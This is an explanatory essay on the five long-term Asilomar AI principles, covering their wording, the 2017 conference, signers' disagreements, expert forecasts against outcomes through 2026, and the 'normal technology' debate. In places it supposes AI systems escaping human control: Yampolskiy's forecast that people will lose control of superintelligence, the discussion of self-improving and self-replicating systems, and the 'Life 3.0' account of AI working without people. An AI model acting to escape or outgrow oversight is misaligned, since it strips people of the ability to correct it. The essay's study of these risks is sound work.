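# The Asilomar long-term AI principles: capability limits, catastrophic risk, self-improvement and superintelligence

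## What do the five long-term principles say, and where did their ideas come from?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an organisation that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology, drew them up with the participants of a conference at Asilomar, on the coast of California, in January 2017. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five statements on research, then thirteen on ethics and values, including privacy, human control and autonomous weapons. The last five, numbers 19 to 23, are headed "Longer-term Issues". They concern AI systems that did not exist in 2017 and that might change the course of life on Earth, improve or copy themselves, or outthink every human.

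Metz (2017) recalled in *Wired* that geneticists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and set guidelines for the new field of genetic engineering. The 2017 meeting drew on more professions. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists economists, lawyers and philosophers alongside Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, so the meeting included people who went on to lead three of the main AI developers.

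The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* reports that 5,720 people have signed the principles. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96*, a 2023 resolution supporting the principles, lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people, which adds up to the same total and means that fewer than a third of the signers were AI or robotics researchers.

### The text of numbers 19 to 23

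Under Principle 19, Capability Caution, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do, because experts do not agree. Someone who plans on the assumption that machines can never do original science, for example, would violate it. The principle covers only upper limits, so it does not rule out confidently expecting AI to overtake humanity within ten years, although that is a strong assumption too.

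According to Principle 20, Importance, the arrival of advanced AI "could represent a profound change" in the story of life on this planet, and people should plan for it and manage it with care and resources to match. A profound change in the history of life is a far larger claim than one in the history of industry, but because the principle uses "could", signers had to accept only that such a change was possible.

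Principle 21, Risks, requires efforts to plan for and reduce the risks of AI to be "commensurate with their expected impact". It covers every AI risk, but especially catastrophic and existential ones. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of human extinction, such as a pandemic that kills millions but from which societies recover. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived it. In decision theory, expected impact ordinarily means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a million deaths has the same expected impact as an accident certain to kill 10,000 people, so an unlikely disaster can deserve as much effort as a smaller one that is likely, if it is bad enough.

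The narrowest of the five is number 22, Recursive Self-Improvement, which calls for "strict safety and control measures" only for AI systems that meet two conditions. Someone must have designed the system to improve itself repeatedly, with each gain helping towards the next, or to self-replicate, which means setting up working copies of itself. The process must also be one that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". "Quality" most naturally refers to self-improvement and "quantity" to replication. The word "designed" could exclude some similar cases. A company that uses an ordinary programming assistant to write the training software for its successor has not obviously designed a self-improving system, though the result may be much the same.

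Principle 23, Common Good, is the only one of the 23 that mentions superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. It permits people to develop superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not just one country or organisation. A signer could think superintelligence desirable, dangerous or impossible and still agree that, if anyone builds it, it should serve everybody.

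### What the wording leaves open

Of the five principles, only number 21, on catastrophic risk, and number 22, on runaway self-improvement, use the word "must". The other three use "should", as does nearly all of the longer list, where the one other "must" is in a rule against using personal data to curtail people's liberty. The stronger wording in 21 and 22 fits the idea that people wanted to allow the least latitude on those two dangers, though it is then odd that the superintelligence principle uses only "should".

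The long-term principles are even less clear about who should act. Number 19 uses "we", which might mean the signers, AI researchers or humanity at large. The other four don't name anyone. Risks must be "subject to" planning, and self-improving systems "subject to" controls, but the principles don't specify who should do the planning or controlling. A government, a company and a university laboratory could each read number 21 and conclude that the job belonged to one of the others. Principles elsewhere on the list do name actors. For example, "teams developing AI systems" should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and "designers and builders" carry moral responsibility for how people use their systems.

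The five principles also leave their key terms undefined. They don't specify how advanced "advanced" AI is, which measures count as "strict", or how many people must share an ideal before it is "widely shared". Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who signed the principles, thought the profound change would begin before AI reached the advanced stage. The principles set no deadlines, and no body checks compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented them as material for discussion and as "aspirational goals".

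Some signers endorsed the principles despite seeing gaps in them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, explained his reasons in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). Several bodies had recently issued their own lists of principles, and Lin valued this one as an attempt to consolidate them, though he thought it would take work to clarify. He found the word "commensurate" in principle 21 unclear, because a response could be proportionate to the probability of a harm, to the damage, or to the two multiplied together, and these can lead to different conclusions. He thought principle 23 was good but broad, since somebody would have to decide whose ethics to follow. He also doubted that principles could be the main line of defence, because they would not stop many people from doing bad things.

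### The 90% rule

The looseness comes partly from how the list was made. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process. Before the conference, the organisers condensed the views in existing reports on AI into draft principles, surveyed the people who were coming, and heavily revised the draft based on their replies. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft, added principles, improved existing ones and, in several cases, wrote rival versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version of each principle. The 23 on the final list each had the support of at least 90% of participants.

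IIIM (2017), an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, reported 150 participants. If all of them answered the final survey, just sixteen objectors were enough to block a wording.

In a group of a hundred voters, sixty might expect machines to overtake people this century and forty might think such talk premature. A statement predicting that machines will overtake people would get sixty votes and one dismissing the idea would get forty, so both would fail. But a statement that nobody knows where the limits lie could get all hundred, because both camps can accept it without giving anything up. A high threshold for approval therefore favors statements that people can support for different reasons.

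Something similar happened with Capability Caution. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he agreed with it because scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But he thought it hinted that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he feared that this would draw attention away from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists armed with AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on computer security at the University of Louisville, also signed. He argued that safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, by assuming that AI will become as capable as it possibly can. If they turn out to be wrong, he said, nothing is lost. The principle both men signed leaves open their disagreement over whether preparing for a danger that never arrives does harm by taking attention from other dangers.

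In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Wisconsin, took principles 19 and 20 to describe the "unlimited potential" of AI to transform life on Earth, and he thought the description was correct. But principle 19 doesn't make that claim, because declining to assume a limit is different from asserting that there is none.

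The agreement can't fairly be put down to vagueness alone. "Strict safety and control measures" is fairly strong language, and the attendees, many of them sceptics, accepted it, possibly because most people think a machine that could quickly multiply or upgrade itself would need close control. The 90% is a share of the people FLI had brought together, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. But it does show that the subject had become respectable enough for prominent researchers to publicly endorse a sentence about superintelligence.

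### How far off this looked in January 2017

The best-known AI system of the time was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that could play the board game Go and nothing else. In March 2016 it had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. On 4 January 2017, during the workshop that preceded the Asilomar conference, DeepMind revealed that an anonymous online player who had just won 60 games against top professionals was a new version of the program.

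DeepMind had come nearer to generality with its Atari work, published in *Nature* in 2015. Its researchers gave a single learning method only the screen pixels and the score, and it learned to play more than half of 49 old video games about as well as a professional human tester, or better. But a new network had to be trained from scratch for each game, and the method made no progress in games that required long planning before the first reward.

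Outside games, AI in January 2017 could recognise speech, label photographs and translate passably. No large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, was in public use. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design these models use, five months after the conference, and ChatGPT came out almost six years after it. The term "frontier model", now used for one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, would have had little to refer to, because the most impressive systems were specialised. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was a research ambition with no agreed route, and superintelligence was more distant still.

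The programme reflected the doubt. One session was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", and a workshop panel debated whether self-improving AI would have a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. Takeoff is the rise from roughly human ability to something far greater. According to Metz, much of the talk was about jobs. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and sat on the panel about human-level AI, told Metz that he disliked discussions of superintelligence because they distracted from real problems. Even so, few of those present seem to have thought the field had stopped advancing. After the economist Andrew McAfee gave a talk on automation and the middle class, several leading AI researchers warned him that he was underestimating the rate of change.

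### Earlier sources

The ideas behind the five principles all predate 2017. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea behind principle 22 in a 1965 paper, reproduced in part in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and reasoned that it could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought together self-improvement, existential risk and a principle of the common good in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and he spoke at Asilomar.

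The closest forerunner of the principles was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for more research into making AI systems reliable and useful to society. Galef (2015) announced the letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January 2015, after an earlier FLI conference in Puerto Rico. It has 11,251 signatures, about twice as many as the principles. Six of the seven members of the committee that organised the scientific side of the 2017 conference had signed it. Two of those six, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had also chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main American association in 2008 and 2009.

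The letter was milder than the principles. Its signers hoped for an end to disease and poverty and recommended avoiding "potential pitfalls", without specifying any. It did not mention superintelligence, self-improvement or human extinction. Two years later FLI presented principles covering all three subjects to a similar group of people, with extinction covered by the word "existential", and at least nine in ten of them agreed.

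## Was it right to warn against assuming limits on what AI can do?

Principle 19, Capability Caution, warns only against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI. Conn's *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017), FLI's commentary from that February, goes further. Conn wrote that until there was concrete evidence of what AI could achieve, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits", and that people should plan for anything.

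The difference between the text and the commentary affects decisions about spending. Suppose that safeguards against a very capable AI would cost $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion if such an AI appeared. By expected value, they are worth buying if the probability of that AI is above 1%. A planner who follows the text can settle on 0.5% or 40%, as long as the figure fits the evidence and leaves room for error, but one who follows the commentary treats the probability as 100% and always buys. Always buying is sensible only if the safeguards are cheap, or if the loss is so large that they would be worth buying at any plausible probability.

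### Why people with opposite aims signed it

Roman Yampolskiy's rule of planning for the worst case comes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about their cipher except the key, because a cipher that withstands such an attacker will also withstand one who knows less.

But cryptographers can easily prepare for the worst case, because each bit they add to a key makes almost no extra work for the user and doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Nobody has found a comparably easy defence against a maximally capable AI, and Yampolskiy doubted that one exists. He predicted in Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017) that people would lose all control over superintelligent systems. If there is no defence, preparing for the worst case would mean not building such systems, which would be a large sacrifice if the worst case could never have happened.

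Cryptographers also assume limits. Most ciphers rely on the belief, generally unproven, that no attacker can quickly solve a certain mathematical problem. In November 2026 an Anthropic model found a faster quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind newer systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break the American standards but expected it to improve. Cryptographers therefore assume the worst about what an attacker knows, set a limit on what the attacker can compute, and revise that limit as they learn more. This practice is closer to the text of principle 19 than to the commentary.

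Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, agreed with the principle for nearly the opposite reason. He described intelligence as the ability to take in information from all sources, predict the future and adapt to it, and he saw no reason why machines could not do that. He worried about losing the benefits, and said in Conn's *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (2017) that he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". That phrase mixes limits that machines might hit with limits that people might impose. Principle 19 concerns only the first kind, and somebody could consistently believe that AI has no natural limit and still want the law to set one. Banavar also made his own assumption that autonomous AI was "too far out" to matter yet and that people working alongside AI would transform the world instead. His IBM colleague Francesca Rossi likewise saw no upper limit, but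 she was talking about systems that help people make decisions.

Dan Weld worried that the principle would distract people from nearer problems. The text gives no date and does not mention danger, so his worry rested on what it implied. He had some grounds for it, because he had met people at the workshop who believed that superhuman AI was close. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* he added that intelligence is a poor guide to danger. A trading program at the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, although it was far less intelligent than the Go program AlphaGo, which has never hurt anyone. He argued that danger depends on how much a system can do without supervision and how well people have constrained it. This is a good reason to study simple systems too, but it does not show that attention to superhuman AI reduces attention to job losses or terrorism,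 and Weld offered no evidence that it does.

### What experts expected in 2016 and 2023

In September 2016, four months before the conference, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published the first of its periodic reports, written by seventeen people. Its *Overview* made the kind of assumption that principle 19 discourages, stating that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Saying that such robots are probably impossible goes beyond a forecast to claim a limit on what AI can do, and the overview gives no argument for that claim.

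The 2016 panel was more careful elsewhere. *100 Year Study on AI* (2016), a slide presentation by Eric Horvitz, who founded the study and helped to organise Asilomar, quotes the panel's judgement that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely "in the near future". *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) still placed general intelligence much further off than specialised systems. The panel had also observed that each application of AI took years of dedicated research and a design of its own. That was true at the time, but it no longer holds, because a single frontier model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

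For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, each respondent estimated how likely AI was to reach a milestone by various years. The team averaged the resulting probability curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

For mathematical research, that year was about 2059. To meet the milestone, AI had to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, on its own, and choose which theorems to prove. Only 31 people answered that question, so the exact year means little. But Grace (2017) noted that mathematical research was one of four tasks, out of 32, that respondents did not expect AI to achieve within ten years, however the team asked. Another, expected in about 2050, was matching the best students in the Putnam competition,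 a notoriously hard American mathematics contest.

The answers about AI research itself depended heavily on the wording of the question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked one group when there would be an even chance that machines could do an AI researcher's whole job, and the median answer was in 50 years, or about 2066. It asked another group for the probability that this would happen within 50 years, and the median answer was 10%. The groups were random halves of the same population, so their answers should have agreed. People answering in years also expected machines to do every task better than humans within 40 years, ten years before they expected machines to do an AI researcher's job, which is presumably one of those tasks. Researchers who give such inconsistent answers do not have a settled view of the limits of AI. This is stronger support than open disagreement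 would be for the premise of principle 19, that there was no consensus.

Expectations then moved quickly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 296 researchers expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, at least fifteen years earlier than respondents had in 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after a year of ChatGPT. These respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, while those in a similar survey only a year earlier had said 2060. Mathematics still looked distant to them, with publishable theorems expected in 2045 and the solution of a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050.

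### What happened in mathematics

One of the seven was solved three years after that survey. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

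The survey's milestone required AI to solve such a problem with no further human input. The Riemann proof does not quite meet that condition, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other results came closer to meeting the condition. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether certain operations on infinite-dimensional spaces must leave some smaller part of the space fixed as a whole. An internal model found a counterexample, showing that they need not. So the forecast was wrong by more than twenty years on any reasonable reading of the milestone.

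AI has also largely reached the 2016 milestone for research mathematics, about 33 years earlier than the survey forecast. The least certain part is whether AI can choose which theorems to prove, since most of the celebrated results of 2026 answer questions that people had asked long before. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. Even so, as recently as 2021, AI100's second report listed mathematical discovery among the field's old grand challenges that remained open.

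Test scores rose almost as fast. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a set of expert questions from many disciplines because models had nearly mastered the existing tests. The best model in the paper scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, which the early 2025 models did not have, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools can hardly account for most of the difference. Phan and colleagues did not take the very low scores as a sign of a limit. They thought models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the best models with tools finished that year at roughly that level, making this one of the few forecasts of the period that was about right.

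### Forecasts that assumed too much

Principle 19 does not warn against expecting too much of AI, a mistake researchers have made since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Self-driving cars are the best-known recent example. Communications of the ACM's *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars* recounts that Elon Musk forecast that Tesla would deliver fully autonomous cars by the end of 2021, after making similar forecasts in 2017, 2019 and 2020. The bold predictions in Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* included the one in its title. The Stanford report, though very doubtful about superhuman robots, was also too optimistic about self-driving cars. In *Transportation (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) expected autonomous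 transport to be commonplace soon, perhaps so suddenly that it would surprise the public. In late 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had about 2,500 of them, in a country with nearly 300 million vehicles.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology had just offered a record 1,208 places and that job vacancies in the field were at an all-time high. Software can match radiologists at spotting many conditions in test images, but it often does less well on scans from hospitals outside its training data, and reading scans takes up only part of a radiologist's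 day. Hinton has since accepted that he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong.

If medical schools had taken his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their scans. Yampolskiy's claim that people who overestimate AI will still be in great shape may be true of a laboratory that installs more safeguards than it needs, but it is false of a hospital that stops training doctors, or of a city that cancels a railway because it expects driverless cars.

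In one interview, Weld predicted that computers would drive better than most people before very long, that radiology might follow soon, and that general superhuman intelligence would come long after such specialised skills. He was partly right about driving, since Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same streets. He and many others did not foresee that general-purpose models would solve famous mathematics problems while most people still drove themselves.

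| Made in | Who | Expectation | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI100 | Superhuman robots probably impossible | No such robots, but general-purpose models outdo experts in parts of mathematics |
| 2016 | Stone and colleagues | Autonomous transport soon commonplace | Too early |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Poker good enough to win the World Series: about 2020 | About right: a program beat top professionals in 2019 |
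| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker: about 2022 | Too early: no robot could do it in 2022 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Matching the best Putnam students: about 2050 | About 25 years too late: a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the top human score on the 2024 paper in 2025 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Theorems for top journals: about 2059 | About 33 years too late |
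| 2016 | AI Impacts | An AI researcher's whole job: about 2066, or only 10% likely by then | Still open, though AI does a growing share of the work |
| 2016 | Hinton | Better than radiologists: about 2021 | Too early |
| 2017 to 2021 | Musk | Fully autonomous Teslas: by the end of 2021 at the latest | Too early each time |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | A famous open problem in mathematics: about 2050 | About 24 years too late |
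| 2025 | Phan and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam: 50% plausible by the end of 2025 | About right; 74.2% in November 2026 |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so counting the rows would not show whether experts overestimate AI more often than they underestimate it. But the errors vary by type of task: forecasters expected too much wherever a machine had to deal with streets, cloth or patients, and far too little in mathematics, where all the work is in symbols and a computer can check the answer. Some of the disappointments also reflected slow adoption rather than lack of ability. A car that drives well in Phoenix still needs permits, maps and a factory before it becomes common elsewhere, and people who regard AI as a "normal technology" emphasize such delays.

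Strictly speaking, only the first row tests principle 19. A researcher who expects publishable theorems in 2059 is guessing about timing, not assuming an upper limit. But for someone planning the next ten or twenty years, a capability forty years away is in practice the same as an impossible one, and nobody who trusted the survey in 2016 would have prepared for machine mathematicians in 2026. Following either the principle's text or the commentary would have protected such a planner, but following the commentary's rule would also have meant closing the radiology schools.

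The commentary gave its advice to everyone who makes plans, and they would have been better served by a rule against strong assumptions in either direction, with separate estimates for different kinds of task. Warning only against underestimating AI can be defended, because the principle heads a list that is mostly about danger. A safety team that underestimates a system finds out when the system does something the team thought it could not do, while companies that overestimate AI usually lose their own money.

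### Assumed limits and proved limits

The principle is about assumptions, so it does not cover limits that have been proved. Two results from late 2026 illustrate the difference.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each involving at most three of them, the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis was that they could reduce it only by a constant factor, so that for some fixed number *δ* greater than zero, every method would need at least about 2^(*δn*) steps. Researchers had failed to do better for so long that they built a large body of theory on the hypothesis, showing that if it held, hundreds of other problems had to be hard as well.

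In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit that researchers had expected but never proved. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^*o*(*n*) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any positive *δ*, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(*δn*) steps once the puzzle is large enough. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that its model had found the core of the method without human input. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

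The theorists had nevertheless met the standard of principle 19. They called the idea a hypothesis and stated in each paper which results depended on it, so when it proved false, everyone knew which results to recheck. The Stanford panel did not say which of its conclusions depended on "probably even possible".

Matrix multiplication, by contrast, turned out to be harder than many mathematicians expected. Computers constantly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices, for graphics, physics and AI itself. The schoolbook method for two *n*-by-*n* grids takes about *n*³ steps. Since 1969 mathematicians had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2, since just writing out the answer takes *n*² steps. Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of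 9/4 and then proved that no method can have a lower one. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes a trillion steps and the new one takes a billion. The proof rules out the hundred million steps that people had hoped for.

Here the common assumption was too optimistic, and an AI proved the limit. Planners can be certain that no future system, however intelligent, will multiply large matrices with an exponent below 9/4, just as none will find the largest prime number. But such theorems don't stop AI from surpassing people, because they limit human calculation just as much.

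### Has anyone proved that AI cannot match people?

Proving that machines must fall short of people requires a limit that applies to machines but not to brains. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he had found one in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, while a machine following the rules cannot prove it, so no machine equals a mind. The usual reply is that a person can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about the rules of their own thinking, if it has any. A machine can also reason that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, which is all the person has established.

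Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more modern argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a machine could in principle think as people do. But they deny that anyone could find the right program in a feasible amount of time by training on data.

Their proof generously allows an imaginary engineer to draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, and to use any learning method. She has to find a program, within a given length, whose behaviour fits the human pattern slightly more often than chance would. The paper shows that a fast method for doing this would also give a fast way to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than a guess. Theorists have strong grounds for thinking that no fast way exists, because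 it would also yield fast methods for thousands of notoriously hard problems, including 3-SAT. The paper concludes that any AI system built in the near future can be at best a "decoy", which looks like human thought without being it.

The argument depends on an unproved but reasonable assumption about those hard problems. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not disprove this assumption, since 2^*o*(*n*) steps can still be far too many. The serious difficulty, which Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, is that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It shows that no fast method can succeed on every possible collection of examples, including ones contrived to be as hard as possible. But human behaviour is one particular collection, full of regularities. Similarly, no program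 can shorten every computer file, but compression programs work well on ordinary text because it is repetitive.

Guerzhoy argued that to repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One would also have to account for each learning system's bias towards some patterns over others, since the right bias can make a hard problem easy. Children are a reason to doubt that anyone will repair the proof. They learn to behave like the people around them from a modest number of examples, presumably because evolution has given them suitable biases. The theorem does not rule out that engineers could find suitable biases too, by design or by trial and error.

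Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people, and most of the long-term principles do not depend on imitation. An AI could fail to respond as a person would in half of everyday situations and still find security flaws, design a virus or prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scarce computing power may well constrain such a system more than any proven limit on human-like behaviour.

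## Is AI a change in the history of life, or one more powerful technology?

Principle 20, Importance, places advanced AI among events in the history of life. The comparable events are the first cells, the first animals and the first brains that could learn. FLI's commentary, *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017), compared AI only with events in human history. It listed fire, farming and the industrial revolution, and said many people expected AI to "tower over" them.

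### Tegmark's three stages of life

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of FLI, explained what the larger claim would mean in his book *Life 3.0*, published seven months after the conference. He defines life broadly, as a process that can maintain its complexity and copy itself, so life need not consist of cells. He divides life into three stages, according to how much of itself it can design. He calls the body "hardware", and knowledge and behaviour "software".

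Bacteria belong to the first stage. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its DNA encodes both the filaments it swims with and the rule for when to turn. It can't learn a better rule, though its descendants may evolve one. Humans belong to the second stage. They inherit their bodies but can learn a language or a trade within one lifetime. Tegmark estimates that the connections in a human brain store about 100 terabytes of information and human DNA about one gigabyte, so people can learn far more than they inherit.

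Life in the third stage could redesign its body as well. People already do this a little, with pacemakers and artificial knees, so Tegmark suggests that humans might count as Life 2.1.

For now, AI is a tool of Life 2.0. To be Life 3.0, it would have to write its own software, design and build its own hardware, and keep copying itself, all without depending on people. It has come furthest with software, since models now write most of the code at leading AI companies, although people still direct the work. It has hardly started on hardware. AI has helped engineers design parts of chips, but people run the mines, factories and power stations that chips require, and AI would soon stop if they all stopped work.

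Tegmark's definition does not require the change to be fast. If machines took two centuries to take over the chip factories, that would still be one of the largest changes in four billion years of life. Showing that AI will transform the economy slowly therefore does not refute principle 20.

In Davey's *Transcript* (2017), an interview about the book, Tegmark gave a separate reason for treating AI differently. People learned to manage fire and cars by making mistakes and then inventing fire extinguishers and seat belts. With superhuman AI, he argued, they might not get a second chance. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, so the argument depends on how bad the worst mistake could be and doesn't require a technology to be alive or intelligent.

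### The objections of 2017

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher then visiting the Technical University of Berlin, told Conn that the principle would be equally true of any technology that changes society. He mentioned the steam engine, the internet, social media and fire, and thought people had failed to plan properly for the last three.

Walsh was right that the second half of the principle applies to other technologies, since people should plan carefully for any technology with effects that large. The first half is harder to apply to something like the steam engine, which could not design a better version of itself. Fire is his best example, because the anthropologist Richard Wrangham has argued that cooking allowed our ancestors to evolve smaller guts and larger brains. If Wrangham is right, one technology has already changed the history of life, which makes it easier to believe that another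 could.

Other researchers thought the principle focused too far in the future. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who expected the change to start before AI was "advanced", worried that political systems give people little reason to plan for the long term. Stefano Ermon of Stanford thought that AI well short of human level might change daily life more than computers had, though he admitted this was hard to plan for. Bart Selman of Cornell described a danger from "dumb AI": a self-driving car does not understand that it is driving, but its passengers may trust it as if it did. He expected that danger to fade as machines improved. None of the three denied the principle, but they wanted people to start planning sooner.

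The words "could represent" make principle 20 almost impossible to refute. Even if AI in 2100 is only excellent office software, it will still be true that in 2017 it could have become more. The later debate has been about how likely the change is, how fast it would come and whether people would stay in charge. Principle 20 covers none of these questions.

### The case for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against treating AI as exceptional in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity. They divide progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations restructure around them. They argue that each stage has its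 own limit on how fast it can go, so faster research does little to speed up the others.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from it. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The American company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis. That made the program look accurate on old records, but a doctor who has prescribed the treatment no longer needs the warning. When hospitals used the program, it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such errors are hard to find before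 a system is in use, so careful institutions will keep adopting AI slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm.

Their argument about control is more ambitious. They say that people today are far more capable than their ancestors of 50,000 years ago, with much the same brains, because people now have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable, and the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. They expect AI alone to far outperform people working with AI at only a few tasks, such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the result. They also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

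Narayanan and Kapoor have always allowed for an exception to their thesis. They conceded in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan repeated in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds unless a break of this kind occurs. He and Kapoor could therefore sign principle 20 without contradicting themselves.

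### The case for a break with the past

When earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved to others. If AI could do every task better than people, including any new ones, people would have no tasks left to move to. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability.

The comparison with electricity also weakens as AI becomes more capable. Factory owners had to rebuild factories around electric motors, but a firm could give work to a sufficiently capable AI much as it does to a new remote employee. The AI could also plan any reorganisation the firm needed.

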